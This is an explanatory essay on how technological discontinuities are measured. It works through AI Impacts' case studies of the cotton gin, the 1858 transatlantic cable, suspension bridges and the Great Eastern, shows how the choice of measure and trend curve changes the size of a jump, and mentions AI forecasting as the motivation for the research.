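# Measuring technological discontinuities: how the choice between performance, cost and impact changes the verdict

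## What it means for progress to be discontinuous

The atomic bombs of 1945 released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as any earlier explosive, a gain that would have taken about seven thousand years at the previous rate of progress. They brought no clear gain in energy per dollar. Both comparisons come from *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014), an early case study by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop. Whether the bomb counts as a discontinuity therefore depends on whether progress is measured per kilogram or per dollar.

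A technological discontinuity is a jump in a measure of progress to a value far above what its earlier trend predicted. The term is narrower than "breakthrough", which people use for almost any invention that became famous.

### Years ahead of trend

A worked example in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) shows how to size a jump in years. Suppose that the record on some measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been climbing by two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. That is 200 units of progress, which the old trend would have needed 100 years to produce. Only five years have gone by, so the development is 95 years ahead:

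200 units ÷ 2 units per year − 5 years = 95 years of progress

Put another way, on the old trend the record would stand at 610 today and would not reach 800 for another 95 years.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. The example is moderate but close to the upper limit, since a score of 810 would have made it large. Steps of less than 10 years do not count, which excludes a 2007 step in computer chess ratings that AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts at a little over five years.

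Because the calculation subtracts the elapsed time, it counts only progress that comes earlier than expected. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* points out that if nothing improves for a hundred years and then the century's expected progress arrives in a day, the discontinuity is zero. People alive on that day would presumably still find the change abrupt.

The first step on a new measure also needs separate treatment. The number of Xootr scooters (a brand of kick scooter) went from zero to one on the first day of production, which equals infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate of zero. AI Impacts excludes such cases because every measure that starts at zero has one. Its researchers doubt that this hides much of importance. They argue that if a new machine suddenly had some trait that could transform the economy, the effect should also appear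 on an older and broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit.

The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, is only as reliable as the trend used to calculate it. When data are sparse or erratic, the next point can fall far from the researcher's best guess without being surprising. AI Impacts therefore had a researcher judge whether each jump departed clearly from a well-established trend, and called those that did robust. A jump can be large without being robust. Data on European book production, for instance, come only every fifty or hundred years, and Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, finds it unsurprising that such a noisy series is sometimes a century ahead of the best-guess curve. Ten events in the investigation produced jumps that were both large and robust.

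### Jumps belong to trends, not to inventions

Whether an invention was a discontinuity depends on the measure used. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, which worked for about a month in 1858, is an example. Before it, a message between New York and London had to travel by sea, which took more than a week even on a record-breaking steamer. For a message of 140 characters, the cable was about two thousand years ahead of trend. But it transmitted slowly, and one message of 98 words took 16 hours. At that rate, a text of 1,400 words would have taken more than nine days, about as long as the crossing. Grace notes that anything longer would have gone faster by sea, so the cable may have been no progress at all for long messages.

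One event can also produce jumps in several trends at once, and anyone can add trends by defining near-copies of the same measure. A raw count of discontinuities is therefore fairly meaningless. Grace prefers to count the events that produced them, or to calculate the fraction of trends with a jump.

### Four kinds of measure

Measures differ in how close they come to what people want from a technology. A washing machine's top spin speed is a feature measure, because a fast spin is desirable but isn't the main point of owning the machine. The amount of laundry it cleans in a day is a performance measure, because it is close to the purpose of doing laundry. The cost per clean load is a value measure, because it compares performance with cost. The number of hours households spend on laundry each week is an impact measure, because it tracks what changed in the world once people had the machines.

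AI Impacts uses slightly different names, and has no single label for the last kind.

| Kind of measure | AI Impacts' label | Example from its case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Feature | Size of the largest ships |
| Performance | Performance proxy | Cotton cleaned per person per day |
| Value | Value proxy | Real price of books |
| Impact | None; closest to "industry" and "societal" | Deaths from syphilis |

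The words "industry" and "societal" come from AI Impacts' second way of sorting measures, by what they describe. Technical measures concern basic physical quantities such as the intensity of light, product measures concern usable goods or services, industry measures cover a whole trade (total books produced, for example), and societal measures concern society at large. Each measure gets a label from both lists, so the size of the largest ship is a "product feature". Industry and societal measures correspond only loosely to impact measures. A count of all the books printed is somewhere between output and impact, because it doesn't show whether anyone read them.

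The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, shows that a technology can be far ahead of trend in one feature and still do badly as a business. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which by the usual calculation put it around 400 years ahead of trend in size. Grace reports that its owners apparently never filled the cargo holds, and that they ran it at a loss for years before selling it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable.

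The atomic bomb was a jump in energy per kilogram, a feature measure, but not clearly a jump in energy per dollar, a value measure. The difference matters because, as AI Impacts observes, some plausible theories of continuous progress predict steady improvement in cost-effectiveness much more strongly than in energy per kilogram. Gradualists, who expect progress on the measures that matter to be mostly smooth, can therefore accept the jump of seven thousand years in energy per kilogram without changing their view much.

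### Who has asked, and why

Scholars of industry wrote about technological discontinuities long before AI Impacts did, but they meant something else by the term. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson established their usage in *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986). *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) quotes their definition of a discontinuity as an advance so great that older technologies cannot compete with it, however much their makers enlarge or refine them. Tushman and Anderson studied how such advances affected established firms. They called an advance "competence-enhancing" if it built on what those firms already knew and "competence-destroying" if it demanded new skills. Electronic calculators were competence-destroying. Rothaermel and Hill describe how they devalued the engineering knowledge of the companies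 that made electromechanical calculators, and also those companies' service networks, because the new machines were more reliable and did not need servicing. According to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, Tushman and Anderson tested their ideas on airlines, cement and minicomputers.

Tushman and Anderson's definition compares a new technology with its rivals, while AI Impacts compares it with a forecast. If a product wiped out its competitors exactly when the trend in price and performance predicted, Tushman and Anderson would call it a discontinuity, but AI Impacts would measure a discontinuity of zero years.

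In *On the Definition and Measurement of Technological Discontinuities*, Ehrnberg (1995) reviewed the older literature and found "great confusion" about what changes discontinuously. Most of the researchers who treated technological change as a change in competence did not report how they had measured its degree. The doctoral thesis *Technological Discontinuities and Industrial Dynamics* (1996) combines two strands of this literature by defining a discontinuity as a substantial change in the competences needed to design and produce something, which often also changes its ratio of price to performance.

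AI Impacts took up the subject at the end of 2014, asking whether AI would improve in one massive leap, as some observers expected. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) lists their reasons, for example that software seems open to sudden insights and that nobody has to build a factory to put a new algorithm to use. Grace thought the question worth investigating because the answer affects how well people can predict when AI will reach human level. They can learn a good deal by watching how fast AI is improving or how quickly it replaces workers if progress is gradual, but much less if it comes in leaps.

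The answer also affects what people should prepare for. A large jump on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, would make it easier for one company or state to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. According to AI Impacts, gaining such an advantage arguably requires a large jump. To estimate the odds of one, its researchers looked for jumps in the history of ships, bridges, explosives and many other things. They planned to use the frequency of these jumps as a starting point and then adjust it for whatever is special about AI. Because they searched where they suspected jumps, their frequencies are at best a rough upper limit for technology in general.

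The main results appeared in April 2020, and AI developers have since relied on them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to the resources that go into them, and it cites the investigation as part of its evidence. That assumption allows the company to test its safety methods on each generation of systems and plan for the capabilities it can foresee, without having to be ready at all times for an arbitrarily powerful system.

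### A jump in level or a faster pace

A discontinuity is a jump in level, which is different from a lasting change in the rate of growth. When the jump happens, nobody can tell whether the growth rate will also change. In the earlier example, the record jumped to 800 when the old trend would have given 610. If progress then returns to two units a year, the record ten years later is 820 against an expected 630, and the lead over the old trend is still 95 years. If the record instead grows by 40 units a year, it reaches 1,200 in the same period, and the lead grows to 285 years.

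A jump in progress and a change in the rate of progress can each occur without the other. Land speed records rose by about 1.8 miles per hour each year until jet-propelled cars arrived, and by about 164 afterwards. Yet when AI Impacts measures each record against the average rate of progress since the first, it finds no jump equal to even ten years of progress. Splitting the history into several shorter trends yields four moderate jumps, the largest equal to 25 years. Printing looks similar, since the press's clearest effect on book production was to shorten the time output took to double from 104 years to 43.

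More often, a jump and a change in the rate of progress come together. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. In 1987, a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which this had been observed from over 30 kelvin to over 90. AI Impacts counts that as a jump of 140 years of progress at the previous rate of 0.41 kelvin a year. After the jump, the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow.

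The new pace does not always last. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13. Then the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, and about a century later they reached 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

Researchers therefore have to decide when a change of pace counts as a new trend. AI Impacts generally starts a new trend at the third point, after two fast steps in a row, so the first steps of a lasting acceleration can be recorded as separate jumps. By this calculation, the Meidum Pyramid, which came straight after Djoser's, is a large discontinuity. Grace does not consider it robust, because the trend was unclear after a single leap as large as Djoser's.

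Both ideas also depend on what progress is plotted against. AI Impacts uses calendar years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses computing power, research effort and data, and does not assume that AI will advance smoothly over time. If AI systems took over much of the research, the amount of research done each month could multiply. Capabilities could then jump relative to calendar time while staying on trend relative to research effort.

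## Choosing what to measure

An invention can be far ahead of trend on one measure and on trend by another, so the choice of measure needs to be justified. The natural place to start is what people wanted the technology for. Magee (2007) does this by first naming a technology's function, then measuring how well the technology performs it as a ratio of output to input.

Suppose someone reports that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997, an example that AI Impacts uses. A researcher could then choose a measure in five steps:

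1. Name the purpose of the activity. People use hooks to catch fish.
2. List possible measures, from feature to impact. The strength of a hook is a feature, the number of fish it catches is performance, the cost of hooks per fish is value, and the amount of fish people eat is impact.
3. Check which of these people were trying to improve. If hooks hardly ever broke, nobody had much reason to make them stronger.
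4. Check that the measure includes costs and side conditions. A hook that catches twice as many fish is less of an advance if it costs ten times as much or works only in calm water.
5. Fix the choice before calculating the jump. Otherwise it is easy to keep whichever measure gives the answer one hoped for.

The check on what people were trying to improve matters because a neglected measure can stand still for decades and then leap when somebody takes an interest. Such a leap may reflect a change in demand more than a change in what was technically possible. (Whether effort also makes progress smooth is a separate claim.)

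Even a sensible measure needs a fuller definition than it usually gets. "Cotton cleaned per day" could mean cotton cleaned in a laboratory or on a plantation. AI Impacts points out that a complete definition would even include how the researcher finds the figure, for example in a source that can be found within a day of searching online.

### The cotton gin

A cotton gin separates cotton fibres from their seeds. Gins before 1793 used rollers to pinch the fibre off in bundles. Eli Whitney's gin, invented that year, had wire teeth that turned through a metal grate and pulled the fibre from the seed. Popular histories credit it with transforming the cotton industry of the American South and prolonging slavery there, so it looks like a good candidate for a discontinuity.

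AI Impacts lists eight measures that a new gin might improve. The table groups them by kind and gives the evidence on Whitney's gin for each, from AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*.

| Measure | Kind | Evidence on Whitney's gin |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton a gin can clean per minute in perfect laboratory conditions | Feature | Whitney's own estimate comes closest, and is implausibly high |
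| Cotton that users clean per day | Performance, or impact if added up over all users | Total US output was already rising steeply |
| Cotton cleaned per worker per day | Performance | 10 to 25 years ahead of trend |
| The same, adjusted for the quality of the cotton and the workers | Performance | No figures; worse fibre, but older foot gins needed more skilled workers |
| Cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton | Value | Unclear; probably no large jump |
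| Injuries to workers | Impact | No figures; some older gins were dangerous |
| Number of gins in use | Impact | The new gin spread fast, but the foot gin survived into the 1860s |
| Value of cotton | Impact | Cotton later exceeded all other US exports combined |

Planters presumably wanted the cheapest way to produce fibre they could sell, so the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton is the measure closest to their purpose. AI Impacts would have preferred it but lacked the data, and used pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day instead. That figure leaves out the price of the machine, which could be as simple as a rolling pin and a board or need horses or a steam engine. It also leaves out skill, injuries and the quality of the fibre, and it counts work done by an ox or a water wheel as the worker's output. Nor does it reflect the size of the machine. If two gins cost the same,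 one that lets two people clean 200 pounds a day is a better buy than one that lets a single person clean 100, yet both score 100 pounds per person.

On this measure, the credible figures are for improved versions of Whitney's gin, which other makers began building almost at once. AI Impacts puts the improved gin, two years after the original, 23 years ahead of trend. The previous record holder was Joseph Eve's mill gin of 1788. Seven years had passed since then, so the gain must have been worth 30 years of progress at the earlier rate. If Whitney's original had been just as good, the same gain would have come in five years:

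Improved gin, 1795: 30 years of progress − 7 years = 23 years ahead

Original gin, 1793, at most: 30 years of progress − 5 years = 25 years ahead

If Whitney's original gin accounted for only half of the improvement since Eve's gin, AI Impacts calculates that it was 13 years ahead. Its overall estimate is therefore 10 to 25 years, a moderate discontinuity. Whitney estimated that two people could clean 2,500 pounds a day, or 1,250 pounds each. Slightly later estimates for similar gins don't reach 400 pounds, so AI Impacts treated his claim as an exaggeration.

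Two earlier and much more obscure machines appear to have made far larger jumps. The foot gin, which enters the data in 1747, left the worker's hands free to feed in cotton. Eve's gin fed itself and ran on animal, wind or water power. Each comes out more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but these figures depend on how slow the earlier progress looks. Up to 1747 the record rises by about 0.05 percent a year. At that rate output takes nearly 1,400 years to double, so any gin twice as good as the last would count as a jump of more than a thousand years. If the sources omit a few gradual improvements, most of the apparent jump could disappear, and AI Impacts thinks its early data very likely omit a lot. Grace does not consider the jump from Whitney's gin robust either, because the trend is noisy and the data are dubious.

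Measuring cost instead of pounds per person makes Whitney's gin look better in some ways and worse in others. Its rivals had costs that the simpler measure leaves out. The foot gin took up a planter's most valuable workers, while Eve's gin was expensive and needed a water wheel or windmill, as well as a building that could withstand the vibration. Whitney's gin could also clean short-staple cotton, which was easier to grow but hard to process, although mills probably needed time to adjust to it. But its wire teeth damaged the fibre, and textile makers complained. AI Impacts could not tell whether the damage outweighed the advantages.

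The adoption of the new gin is mixed evidence about its cost-effectiveness. Most plantations had one within about five years, yet some planters kept using the foot gin for another sixty. A machine that was radically cheaper for everyone would presumably have replaced the foot gin sooner. AI Impacts tentatively doubts that there was a large jump in cost-effectiveness but thinks there may have been a moderate one.

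The trend in US cotton output did not change either. The production figures begin only in 1790, but they rise about as steeply just before 1793 as just after, and rough export figures from the 1780s fit the same trend. This weakens the popular story, which was one reason for suspecting a discontinuity. It does not prove that the gin made little difference, since something other than ginning may have limited output, or the benefits may have taken years to appear. The historian Angela Lakwete, whose book AI Impacts relied on heavily, also describes the history of the American gin as continuous, though she may not mean quite what AI Impacts means by the word.

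### The transatlantic telegraph

The cotton gin lacked data on the measure that mattered most. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable has better records, but the result depends on the task chosen for the comparison. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* compares the average speeds at which real systems could carry a 140-character message across the ocean. By that measure, the cable was 2,085 years ahead of trend, and its more durable successor of 1866 was a further jump of 1,335 years.

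AI Impacts chose 140 characters "somewhat arbitrarily", and the length matters. A ship takes as long to carry a note as a book, while each extra word takes up more time on the cable. The slow message of 98 words was Queen Victoria's greeting to President Buchanan, and it gives a rate:

98 words ÷ 16 hours ≈ 6.1 words per hour

In the nine days (216 hours) of a fast steamship crossing, the cable could send:

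6.1 words per hour × 216 hours ≈ 1,320 words

This is close to Grace's figure of about 1,400 words. For shorter texts the cable was faster than the ship, but its lead shrank as the text got longer. A message of 140 characters, or about 25 words, would take about four hours to send, making the cable more than 50 times as fast as the ship. It was 13 or 14 times as fast for the Queen's 98 words, and less than three times as fast for a text of 500 words.

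The break-even length also depends on which message is used to calculate the transmission rate. The Queen's greeting was unusually slow, partly because the operators stopped for repairs and had to repeat passages. *Messages Carried by the 1858 Atlantic Telegraph Cable* (History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications) includes a log entry for a press report of about 90 words that took nine hours. Cookson's *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable* reports that Buchanan's 143-word reply took ten hours, and that without the cable a dispatch would have taken perhaps twelve days, even using telegraph lines on land.

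| Message that sets the rate | Words per hour | Break-even against nine days | Break-even against twelve days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen's greeting | 6.1 | 1,320 words | 1,760 words |
| Press report | 10 | 2,160 words | 2,880 words |
| President's reply | 14.3 | 3,090 words | 4,120 words |

The cable carried a short note much faster whichever of these choices we make, but the choices affect how long a text had to be before the cable was no improvement.

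Judging by the log, some users did want speed for short messages. On 31 August 1858 the British government used the cable to tell a general in Halifax, Nova Scotia, that the 62nd Regiment was not to return to England. The order, about 160 characters with its addresses, got through in a little over two hours. A similar order to Montreal took about eight hours because the operators in Newfoundland kept asking for repeats. According to an editor's note in the log, the two orders saved the government £50,000 in moving troops. The log is more convincing because Tal Shaffner, who presented it, was promoting a rival route and wanted to show that so long a cable could never pay. AI Impacts' choice of 140 characters may have been arbitrary, but it is close to the length of a message that was worth a great deal to its sender.

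Side conditions, such as whether paying customers could use the line, count against the 1858 cable. On 30 August its main promoter, Cyrus Field, was still asking when it would open for business. Two days later, the company's directors were on their way to Ireland to arrange the opening when the cable carried its last readable words. Measured by how fast an ordinary paying customer could send a message, the 1858 cable was no advance, and the jump came in 1866.

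The restriction to the Atlantic is also a choice. AI Impacts expected it to make a jump more likely, because it excludes technologies that could carry messages only on land or over short distances. Grace has a similar intuition that the top speed of Volkswagens should jump more than that of cars in general, but isn't sure. A broad record can also change abruptly when a fast-improving technology overtakes the old leader.

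Broader measures of telecommunications do look smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) examines the bandwidth-distance product, which multiplies how much information a link can carry per second by how far it can carry it. It reports no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015, and none in the total bandwidth of transatlantic cables between 1956 and 2018. These series compare telecommunications systems with one another and not with mail ships, so they can't show the change that made the 1858 cable remarkable. The smoothness of the longer series also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. If the curve is an ordinary exponential, optical fibre is 27 years ahead of the trend. The jump disappears if the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which AI Impacts thinks fits the data better. In 2023 AI Impacts added a warning that the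 page contains uncorrected errors, though it thinks they probably don't affect the conclusion.

### Choosing the measure after the fact

Because there are so many defensible choices, critics of the research object that anyone who picks a measure after learning what happened can always find one that shows smooth progress. For nuclear weapons, defenders of gradual progress can point to energy per dollar, but the critics doubt anyone would have thought to plot it beforehand. They argue that almost every invention continues some earlier trend if one is free to pick both the measure and the period. The claim that progress is continuous then cannot be wrong, so it doesn't predict anything. Critics add that even if an AI system improved itself into a superintelligence almost overnight, a later writer could plot each version against the one before and find only modest steps.

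People looking for jumps can also choose a measure that favors their conclusion. They can make the 1858 transatlantic cable look more impressive by ignoring how slowly it sent words and counting only the delay before the first signal arrived, which fell from more than a week to almost nothing.

Some arithmetic shows how much this freedom is worth. In Grace's data, 32 percent of trends had at least one jump that was both large and robust. Suppose that every measure of a technology independently had the same chance, and that a researcher tried five of them:

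Chance that at least one has a jump: 1 − 0.68⁵ ≈ 85 percent

Chance that at least one has no jump: 1 − 0.32⁵ ≈ 99.7 percent

If the five measures were independent, about 85 percent of the time some would show a discontinuity and others would not, so the researcher could argue either side. Measures of the same technology tend to move together, so the real chance is lower. A researcher who reports only the most convenient of the five still tells the reader very little.

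Nearly any invention, including the telegraph, was continuous on some measure. The claim that the telegraph was continuous in the time it took to send a short message is more specific. It could have been true, but the telegraph was two thousand years ahead of the earlier trend. The objection defeats only claims that leave the measure unnamed. The remaining problem is how to stop people from choosing the named measure to suit their conclusion.

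### How far the replies succeed

One reply is to exclude contrived measures. AI Impacts left out, for example, the number of live fish in Times Square and the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household discovered a cheap supplier. It also left out near-copies of measures already known to jump, such as explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb. Similarly, its earlier claim that jumps of more than about ten years are rare applied only to "natural and desirable metrics".

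This rule excludes silly measures, but the serious disputes are about reasonable ones, such as energy per kilogram and energy per dollar for explosives. The rule is also one-sided, because AI Impacts wrote it to exclude measures that would obviously contain jumps, while the critics mainly worry about measures chosen for being smooth.

Choosing in advance is a much stronger safeguard, but AI Impacts did not really do this. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions from sources including Facebook, Quora, a public bounty and an image search for abrupt graphs. They then looked for data on related measures and used what they could find. AI Impacts says it had no formal procedure for selecting cases. Which data were easy to find may also have shaped the mix, since at least 24 of the 38 measures in AI Impacts (2015) are features. Selecting cases this way is acceptable for learning how hard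 it is to find large jumps, which was the aim, but it makes the collection a poor test of whether progress is usually smooth.

A fully blind choice of measure is impossible for historical cases, because everyone already knows what the atomic bomb did. The best substitute is evidence of what people wanted before the new technology arrived. For example, textile makers valued long, clean fibre well before 1793, so a measure of cotton gins should include fibre quality, even though this makes Whitney's gin look worse.

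A general rule for choosing measures also helps, because it leaves less room to tailor the choice to each case. Koh and Magee compared energy technology with information technology and found no discontinuities in capability in either, even when one technology largely displaced another. Capabilities grew by 3 to 13 percent a year in energy and by 19 to 37 percent in information technology. This is better evidence for gradualism than a smooth curve found afterwards for a single invention. Choosing measures still takes some judgement, though, since Koh and Magee found them harder to define for energy than for information technology.

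The remaining reply is to report several measures, as AI Impacts did for the gin. Readers can then see that the case for a jump rests on pounds per person and gets little support from cost or national output. This makes selective reporting harder, but a long list can give each side something to quote. Reporting several measures works best when each one is something that somebody needed to know. For example, a government recalling an order to its troops needed to know how fast the cable could carry two dozen words, while a newspaper that wanted a long speech in full needed to know the speed for thousands of words and might have done better to wait for the ship.

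With these safeguards, researchers can test a claim about a particular kind of measure, such as the claim that cost-effectiveness rarely jumps, but not an unqualified claim that technological progress is continuous or that it comes in leaps. The safeguards work better for technologies that don't exist yet, because forecasters can write down the measure, and the result that would prove them wrong, before anyone knows the answer.

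## Calculating the size of a jump

Once a researcher has settled on a measure, a few lines of arithmetic give the size of a jump. The harder part is deciding what the earlier trend was. AI Impacts' method has seven steps:

1. Collect record values. AI Impacts enters the highest figure its researchers are confident of, so a record somewhere between 10 and 12 units becomes 10. If they know only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, they date it to 2015.
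2. Choose the stretch of the past that counts as the trend. If a measure was flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, it may be best to compare a 1992 record only with the years since 1967.
3. Decide whether the trend is linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year). AI Impacts treats a trend as linear if it doesn't curve upwards, leans towards exponential in doubtful cases and rarely tries other shapes.
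4. Calculate the past rate from the first and last records in the stretch. The records in between help the researcher choose the stretch and the shape, but they don't enter the calculation.
5. Convert the new gain into years of progress at that rate.
6. Subtract the years that have passed since the last record.
7. Judge whether the jump is robust.

In the formulas below, V₀ is the first record in the chosen stretch, V₁ is the last record before the new development and V₂ is the new record. Their dates are t₀, t₁ and t₂.

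Linear trend: jump = (V₂ − V₁) ÷ r − (t₂ − t₁), where r = (V₁ − V₀) ÷ (t₁ − t₀)

Exponential trend: jump = ln(V₂ ÷ V₁) ÷ g − (t₂ − t₁), where g = ln(V₁ ÷ V₀) ÷ (t₁ − t₀)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns equal ratios into equal differences. The formulas also work for measures that fall as they improve, such as travel time, because the gain and the rate are then both negative.

### The George Washington Bridge

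Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, illustrates the method with suspension bridges. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York opened with a span of 3,501 feet, or 1,067 metres. On a linear trend:

Past rate: (564 − 176) ÷ 103 years ≈ 3.767 metres per year

New gain: 1,067 − 564 = 503 metres

Jump: 503 ÷ 3.767 − 2 ≈ 132 years

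This agrees with the figure in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* and makes the bridge a large discontinuity. But a researcher could reasonably have started the trend at a later record or drawn an exponential curve. The table repeats the calculation for three starting points, using other record spans that AI Impacts lists.

| First record in the trend | Jump on a linear trend | Jump on an exponential trend |
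|---|---|---|
| 1826 (577 feet) | 132 years | 54 years |
| 1834 (889 feet) | 161 years | 81 years |
| 1869 (1,260 feet) | 166 years | 98 years |

The George Washington Bridge is a large discontinuity on every linear trend in the table and a moderate one on every exponential trend. AI Impacts used linear trends, but its researchers note that the history isn't close to linear or exponential, and that the sizes of the jumps depend a good deal on the trend. They are more confident that the jumps exist than of their sizes. The bridge is one of five that remained discontinuities on all the linear trends they tried.

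The past rate depends only on the first and last records, so one big leap can also make the next one look smaller. The Golden Gate Bridge added another 213 metres to the record in 1937. By then the George Washington Bridge was the last record in the trend and had raised the average rate since 1826 from 3.8 to 8.5 metres a year. At the new rate, the Golden Gate Bridge was 19 years ahead of the trend, which is the figure AI Impacts gives. At the rate before 1931, it would have been about 51 years ahead.

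### Units and curves

The choice of units can matter as much as the choice of trend. Suppose the fastest ships on a route of 1,900 nautical miles reach 20 knots, then 22 knots ten years later and 24 knots ten years after that. An aircraft flies the route at 106 knots in the same year as the 24-knot record. No time has passed since that record, so there is no expected progress to subtract from the jump.

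The same four crossings take 95, 86.4, 79.2 and 17.9 hours. A researcher could fit a straight line to the speeds or the hours, or use an exponential trend.

| Trend | Past rate | New gain | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in speed | 0.2 knots per year | 82 knots | 410 years |
| Linear in hours | 0.79 hours per year | 61.2 hours | 77 years |
| Exponential, in speed or hours | 0.9 percent per year | 4.4 times as fast | 163 years |

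Only the exponential calculation gives the same answer in hours as in speed. The hours are 1,900 divided by the speed, so multiplying the speed by 4.4 divides the hours by 4.4. Taking logarithms of the hours instead of the speeds reverses the sign of both the gain and the past rate, and the signs cancel when one is divided by the other. The length of the route also cancels. The linear answer changes because it depends on differences, and equal steps in speed are not equal steps in hours. Going from 20 to 22 knots saves 8.6 hours, while going from 22 to 24 saves only 7.2.

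Converting units, taking the inverse or cubing a length to get a volume does not change the number of years in an exponential jump, but adding a fixed amount does, because it changes the ratios. For example, if each crossing also involves ten hours in port, the exponential jump in total hours is about 142 years instead of 163.

The exponential trend gives the same result whether the records are in speed or hours, but that doesn't make it correct. The records from before the aircraft hardly help a researcher choose between the three trends, because the curves are almost identical over that period. Halfway through the 20 years, the straight line in speed passes through 22 knots, the exponential curve through 21.9 and the straight line in hours through 21.8. Yet they put the aircraft anywhere from 77 to 410 years ahead of the trend.

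A straight line through the first and last records always gives a larger jump than an exponential curve through the same two records if the measure rises as it improves, and a smaller jump if the measure falls as it improves.

In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere measured jumps in the shortest time taken to circle the Earth, first using the time itself and then its logarithm. Using the logarithm is equivalent to assuming an exponential trend.

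| Year | Change | Jump in plain time | Jump in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | Later voyages after the first two explorers | 203 years | 240 years |
| 1870 | Liners and trains | 740 years | 1,986 years |
| 1931 | Aircraft | 11 years | 40.5 years |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight | 1 year | 27.5 years |

Gagarin's flight is a discontinuity in the record time for circling the Earth only if the trend is measured on a logarithmic scale. On a linear trend, the record was falling by 6.1 hours a year by 1961, so the flight's saving of 31 hours was only about five years of progress. However, a linear trend is a poor guide here because, as Sempere notes, it would eventually predict negative trip times.

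Later data can sometimes settle which curve was right, but then a description of the past may differ from the forecast that people would have made at the time. Korzekwa gives the example of Atlantic steamships, whose progress could have looked linear or exponential when aircraft arrived. Later crossings showed that it was linear. On that trend, ships would have needed about 500 years to match the first transatlantic flight. A forecaster who had assumed exponential progress would have been wrong by far less. (AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts the first non-stop flight, in 1919, more than a century ahead.)

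Korzekwa also points out that a forecaster may know things that the trend data don't show. The 1866 transatlantic telegraph cable was a huge jump from its faulty predecessor, but it performed only about as well as other good cables of its day. A forecaster in 1860 would have asked how soon a company would pay for another attempt and get a normal cable working. AI Impacts mostly described what happened, partly because it did not want to guess what an imaginary forecaster would have thought.

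Researchers can rely less on judgement by testing each curve on data it was not fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight curves this way, from a straight line to a hyperbola. Its researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors over the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process. On three of their four measures, several accelerating curves did well enough that the researchers could not settle on a precise growth rate. This method can rule out bad curves, but it may leave several that imply jumps of quite different sizes.

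### The *Great Eastern*

The *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size, but that figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* gives 416 years for tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and 407 for displacement (the ship's weight), both assuming exponential growth.

AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships of every kind, so it used the Royal Navy's largest battleships instead. Adding the missing merchant ships would hardly shrink the jump. The record for all ships can never be lower than the record for naval ships, and three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship in the world was only about 4 percent larger than the navy's largest. The overall record therefore started at or above the navy's and ended only just above it, so it can't have grown much faster.

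The starting date of the trend makes more difference. The *Great Eastern* came to 22,990 tons by the old measure, against 3,759 for the navy's *Duke of Wellington* of 1852. If the exponential trend starts with the *Hibernia*, a ship of 2,530 tons from 1804, naval tonnage was growing by about 0.8 percent a year:

Past rate: ln(3,759 ÷ 2,530) ÷ 48 years ≈ 0.00825 per year

Jump: ln(22,990 ÷ 3,759) ÷ 0.00825 − 6 years ≈ 214 years

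That is about half of AI Impacts' figure, though still a large discontinuity. Changing the shape of the curve has a much greater effect. AI Impacts found that naval tonnage also fits a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite at a definite date:

Tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

The constants c and d come from the data. If tonnage follows this formula, one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line over time, as it roughly does in the naval figures. The line reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula implies infinitely large ships. On this trend, the *Great Eastern* of 1858 was only 11 years ahead in tonnage. AI Impacts gives "11 or 13" years for its two measures of size.

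The 11 years are the time between 1858 and 1869, when the hyperbola reaches infinity. A hyperbola so close to its limit can't show a large jump, however big the ship. It was also a bad forecast, since ships did not become infinitely large. It is more informative about the earlier naval data. Naval tonnage has eleven jumps of ten years or more when measured against the usual linear and exponential trends, but none when measured against the hyperbola. If growth was steadily speeding up, many of those smaller jumps may come from fitting an exponential curve to something steeper.

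Another way to estimate the discontinuity is to count how long other ships took to catch up. No ship was longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899, 41 years after its launch. A ship with a greater gross tonnage came after 43 years, and one that could carry more passengers after 55. Sempere uses the 41-year wait as an estimate of the discontinuity. This wait includes the faster growth in ship size after 1858, whereas the 416-year jump measures how far the ship was ahead of the old trend.

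### Land speed and the choice of period

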